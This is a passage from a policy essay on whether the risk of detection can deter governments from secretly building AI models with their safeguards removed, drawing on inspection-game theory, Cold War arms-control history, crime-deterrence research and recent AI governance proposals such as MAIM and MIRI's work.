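The formula takes the chance of detection as given, but inspectors decide how hard to look, and their decision depends on how much cheating they expect. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed one for arms control in 1962.

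In the simplest version, a state chooses whether to cheat and an inspector chooses whether to look, neither knowing the other's choice. Suppose the inspector loses 1 unit by looking, which always stops a violation, and loses 20 if a violation goes unstopped. A state that cheats gains 1 if the inspector does not look and loses 9 if the inspector does.

| | Inspector looks | Inspector does not look |
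|---|---|---|
| State cheats | State −9, inspector −1 | State +1, inspector −20 |
| State obeys | State 0, inspector −1 | State 0, inspector 0 |

If the state always obeyed, the inspector would save money by not looking. The state would then do better by cheating, which would give the inspector a reason to look again. The only stable solution is for both to be unpredictable. The inspector looks 10% of the time, just enough to make cheating break even. The state cheats 5% of the time, just enough to make looking worth its cost, since 5% of 20 is 1.

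Some cheating therefore remains, and a harsher penalty does not reduce it. If the state's loss doubled to 18, the inspector would need to inspect only about 5% of the time, but the state would still cheat 5% of the time. Cheating falls only if inspection becomes cheaper or more effective, or if the inspector has more to lose from a violation.

Weak inspections make the result much worse. If each inspection had only a 12% chance of stopping a violation, the inspector would have to inspect 83% of the time to make cheating break even. Inspecting would not be worthwhile until the state cheated about 42% of the time.

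Governments do not choose policies at random, so these percentages are not forecasts. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by announcing a rate of inspection and keeping to it. In the first example, if the inspector firmly committed to inspecting 11% of the time, a rational state would never cheat.

A treaty with a fixed schedule of inspections can include this kind of promise, but intelligence agencies cannot make one convincingly because they keep their methods and targets secret. This makes a self-sufficient state harder to deter, because foreign intelligence provides most of the chance of detecting it.

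### What happens after detection

During the Cold War, governments gave much more thought to detecting violations than to how they would respond to them. In *After Detection*, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) argued that the risk of discovery alone would not deter a government. The government would also have to fear losing more from the victim's response than it had gained from the violation.

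The historical record includes very different responses:

| Violation and year of discovery | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 | Inspectors dismantled it, and sanctions lasted until 2003 | The programme ended |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Israel bombed it | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Iran's enrichment plants, 2002 and 2009 | Sanctions from 2006, a deal in 2015, air strikes from 2025 | The dispute continues |
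| North Korea's undeclared plutonium, 1992 | Negotiations and aid, then sanctions | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| A Soviet radar that broke a missile defence treaty, 1983 | The United States demanded its removal before any new strategic arms agreement | The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1989 | Private diplomatic pressure | Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and faced no sanctions for it |
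| A banned Russian missile, which the United States made public in 2014 | Protests, then American withdrawal from the treaty in 2019 | Russia kept the missile |

The harshest penalties fell on weak states, but neither the penalties nor the threat of more always worked. American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up its programme had not succeeded by November 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). North Korea showed no interest in slowing its work on missiles and other means of delivering nuclear weapons. Both governments had evidently decided that their programmes were worth severe penalties.

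Great powers have faced much milder responses. They can retaliate, and the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its sanctions. Any economic penalty would also hurt their trading partners. The Soviet radar is an encouraging exception, but the United States could withhold a new arms agreement that the Soviet leadership wanted at the time.

Buyers who recently violated American chip controls have faced little punishment. Huawei used shell companies to acquire more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, according to *The H20 Problem*, by the think tank IFP. American officials considered fining the manufacturer, TSMC, $1 billion rather than punishing Huawei, which already had its stockpile. In June 2026 the American Commerce Department even let companies that had bought controlled computing equipment without a licence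 keep using it until further notice, FDD reported.

These buyers would have had little reason to regret their decision. An unrestricted model is even harder to take back, because the owner can copy it.

Exposure may harm a ruler more than it harms the country. Sanctions spread their effects across millions of people, but a court can imprison the leader, who may also lose an election or face resignations and disobedience among the people who carry out orders.

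These domestic penalties vary even among democracies. In August 2022 the head of Greece's intelligence service and one of the prime minister's closest aides resigned during a scandal over phone surveillance. The prime minister's party won the election the following year. In South Korea, parliament impeached the president who had declared martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. He had openly used his power against the legislature, and that is much easier to condemn than possessing a secret tool.

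In an authoritarian state, the ruler may control the courts and face no competitive election. The main danger to the ruler is that rivals within the leadership will exploit the project's discovery, or that officials will stop cooperating.

An unrestricted model could reduce that danger by replacing officials who might disobey. For this kind of ruler, a model that increases the ruler's power therefore also makes being caught less damaging.

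### The case that partial detection is enough

The strongest published support for deterrence comes from the AI Futures Project. In its scenario, a covert project wins only if it stays hidden and advances fast enough to gain a decisive advantage. The forecasters put the chance of doing both below 10% and conclude that a covert project would not be worth attempting.

A cheating state has to both stay hidden and advance fast enough, which makes winning much less likely. A project with a 30% chance of staying hidden, and a 30% chance of advancing fast enough if it did, would win only 9% of the time. If every failure brought the same loss, cheating at those odds would be unprofitable once the loss exceeded about a tenth of the gain from winning, so even a fairly weak penalty could be enough to deter it.

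The estimate applies to one scenario and depends on the deal starting early. The AI Futures Project says in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had started to speed up its own development.

A reader of the scenario objects that China might gain even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would slow American progress. But China would get that benefit by signing the agreement and obeying it, and the chance of losing it is a reason not to cheat. The objection is stronger if China expects the agreement to collapse anyway, because it would then have less to lose.

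That expectation would have some basis. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START and New START agreements between the United States and Russia lasted for decades. The Iranian deal broke down when the United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. A state that expects the same treatment has less reason to comply.

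MIRI hopes to deter covert superintelligence projects both by denial, leaving a project with so few chips that it would be unlikely to succeed, and by punishment, threatening violators with penalties. One member of its team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring.

Deterring a state from removing a model's safeguards would depend entirely on punishment, because the removal needs too few chips for denial to work. The second condition in the AI Futures Project's estimate does not apply, since the state does not have to outpace anyone. It succeeds if it stays hidden, and the illustrative self-sufficient state would have an 88% chance of that in any one year.

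In another proposal, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that rivals would use sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, against any state that made an aggressive bid for control of AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

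The threat of sabotage could deter a state without a treaty or public proof, because a project would be worth much less to a government that expected rivals to disable it whenever it came close to success. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which found that inexpensive attacks could disable today's leading AI data centres for months.

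For sabotage to work, rivals must find the project while it is under way, know where to attack, and fear it enough to risk retaliation. A large training run for a superior AI could meet all these conditions. In September 2026, Wilkins reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* on a call for the United States to prepare for attacks on Chinese data centres. The attacks would aim to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

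A state that strips the safeguards from a finished model presents no such target, because the work takes little time and copies may exist elsewhere. A rival would also have trouble justifying an act of war over a model that was no more intelligent than before.

Sabotage is more relevant if the state is also training a new frontier model in secret, or if it runs an existing model on tens of thousands of chips. Rivals could then attack the chips, though they might still hesitate if the state used the model only against its own citizens.

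Fear of the technology is another restraint in these arguments. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant considers what would happen if the United States and China could both run superintelligence in secret. The deal might then survive only if each government was too worried about losing control of the AI to run it. An unrestricted model inspires much less of this fear, since its owner wants it for its obedience.

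### Why the risk may not deter

A government might gain what it wants before anyone can respond, for example through an AI-assisted coup of the kind Forethought describes. If the illustrative self-sufficient state needed its model for only three months, it would face about a 3% chance of detection, and the loss would have to be 32 times the gain to deter it. A leader whose coup succeeded might then control the courts and the army and so avoid most of the penalty.

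A slower project can also outlast the leader who approved it. If the chance of detection were 12% a year, a leader who expected to leave office in four years would face about a 40% chance of discovery before then. The successor would face most later penalties.

Alternatively, building an unrestricted model may be lawful. Snowden exposed PRISM in 2013, but Congress renewed the surveillance law behind it in 2018 and 2024. The government suffered embarrassment and some diplomatic damage, but it kept the programme. If the harm to a government from exposure of an unrestricted model were only a tenth of what it gained, the chance of detection would have to be above 91% to deter it. The United States has already openly asked companies for models with fewer refusals, so exposure might not embarrass it.

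Leaders can also misjudge the odds of detection. In 1962 Khrushchev expected to install Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba before the United States noticed, but an American spy plane photographed the sites in October, before all the missiles were ready. Leaders respond to the chance of detection they believe they face, so those who greatly underestimate it may not be deterred, while those who overestimate it may comply needlessly. Both errors are hard to correct because intelligence methods are secret.

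Research on crime gives some evidence about how people respond to such risks. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more effectively than a harsher punishment. In the simple formula, doubling a small chance of detection has about the same effect as doubling the loss. If leaders behave like the people in these studies, an enormous penalty will not fully make up for a 12% chance of detection.

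The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is mixed. A Hawaiian probation programme imposed a few days in jail promptly after each violation, such as a failed drug test. In a trial published in 2009, its participants were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. A later trial at four sites in other states found no overall reduction in reoffending.

People's beliefs about punishment may also have little to do with the facts. Gary Kleck and colleagues (2005) surveyed 1,500 residents of 54 large American counties and found almost no relationship between the actual level of punishment in a county and what its residents thought it was.

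These studies are only a loose guide to how states behave. A government that punishes another may suffer retaliation, whereas a court takes little risk in punishing a thief. National leaders have advisers and intelligence agencies, so they may estimate risks better than most offenders, although advisers sometimes tell leaders what they want to hear. Researchers can compare thousands of offenders, but they know of only a few dozen serious violations of arms agreements. They cannot count the governments that considered cheating and decided against it.

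### How fear of discovery changes a project

A risk of detection too small to stop a state from cheating may still affect how it cheats. A government that fears leaks will tell fewer people, use fewer sites and avoid foreign suppliers. These precautions can add a lot to the cost of a large training run, but almost nothing to the cost of removing safeguards.

A model is much harder to keep secret once the state wants to use it on a large scale. Fear of discovery could therefore keep a government from using the model widely, even if it did not keep the government from having one. This would benefit citizens who might otherwise face AI-run surveillance or policing. It would help much less against hacking or weapons research, which a small group can do.

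Pressure can also make a violator more careful. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 removed one of Iraq's routes to a bomb, but Iraq then began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors did not discover its full extent until 1991.

### How suspicion affects rivals

An oversight regime can fail even when no state is cheating, because each may still be unsure whether the others are. Panda and McKeon illustrate how this uncertainty affects planning with the Cold War, when American officials never stopped fearing a Soviet surprise attack. Such fears can lead governments to take costly precautions.

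One example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own forces. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence reduce its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Satellites could settle that question because launchers are large and outsiders can count them, which they cannot do with copies of a model.

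Suspicion can also encourage a state to cheat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. The belief was false, but it helped Soviet scientists justify their own work.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a government thinks it would lose 10 units if only its rival had an unrestricted model, and 1 unit by building its own. It would build one if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that its rival already had one. In the earlier example, five years without an alarm lowered a government's estimate of that chance only from 50% to 37%. Both governments could therefore build unrestricted models as a precaution, even if neither had one at the start.

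Suspicion of military AI is already widespread. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers feared that American AI could help the United States find and attack China's nuclear missiles. Proof that American models had safeguards would do little to calm this fear, because an army could use a model with safeguards for the same task.

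Some proposals would make suspicion easier to manage. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, suggests minimum safety and security standards, checked by audits, for everyone with very large amounts of computing power. Each state would know that its rivals were taking at least basic precautions and would feel less pressure to abandon its own. The audits would not cover a model on sixteen hidden chips, but they could reassure governments about the large systems that worry them most.

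Daley recommends that states agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. A potential violator would then have a clearer idea of what it stood to lose, and other states would be less tempted to ignore a violation or overreact to a rumour. For unrestricted models, a ban on particular uses might be easier to enforce than a ban on possession.

A government can also prepare for a rival's model without knowing whether it exists. MIRI discusses, with mixed feelings, a supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a covert project might have, to estimate how far the covert project could have advanced. Estimating what an unrestricted model could do would be much easier, because open-weight models already give a rough idea. The government could use that estimate to strengthen its computer networks and its defences against biological attack.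 These precautions would also help against other threats, and the government could take them without accusing anyone or building an unrestricted model of its own.
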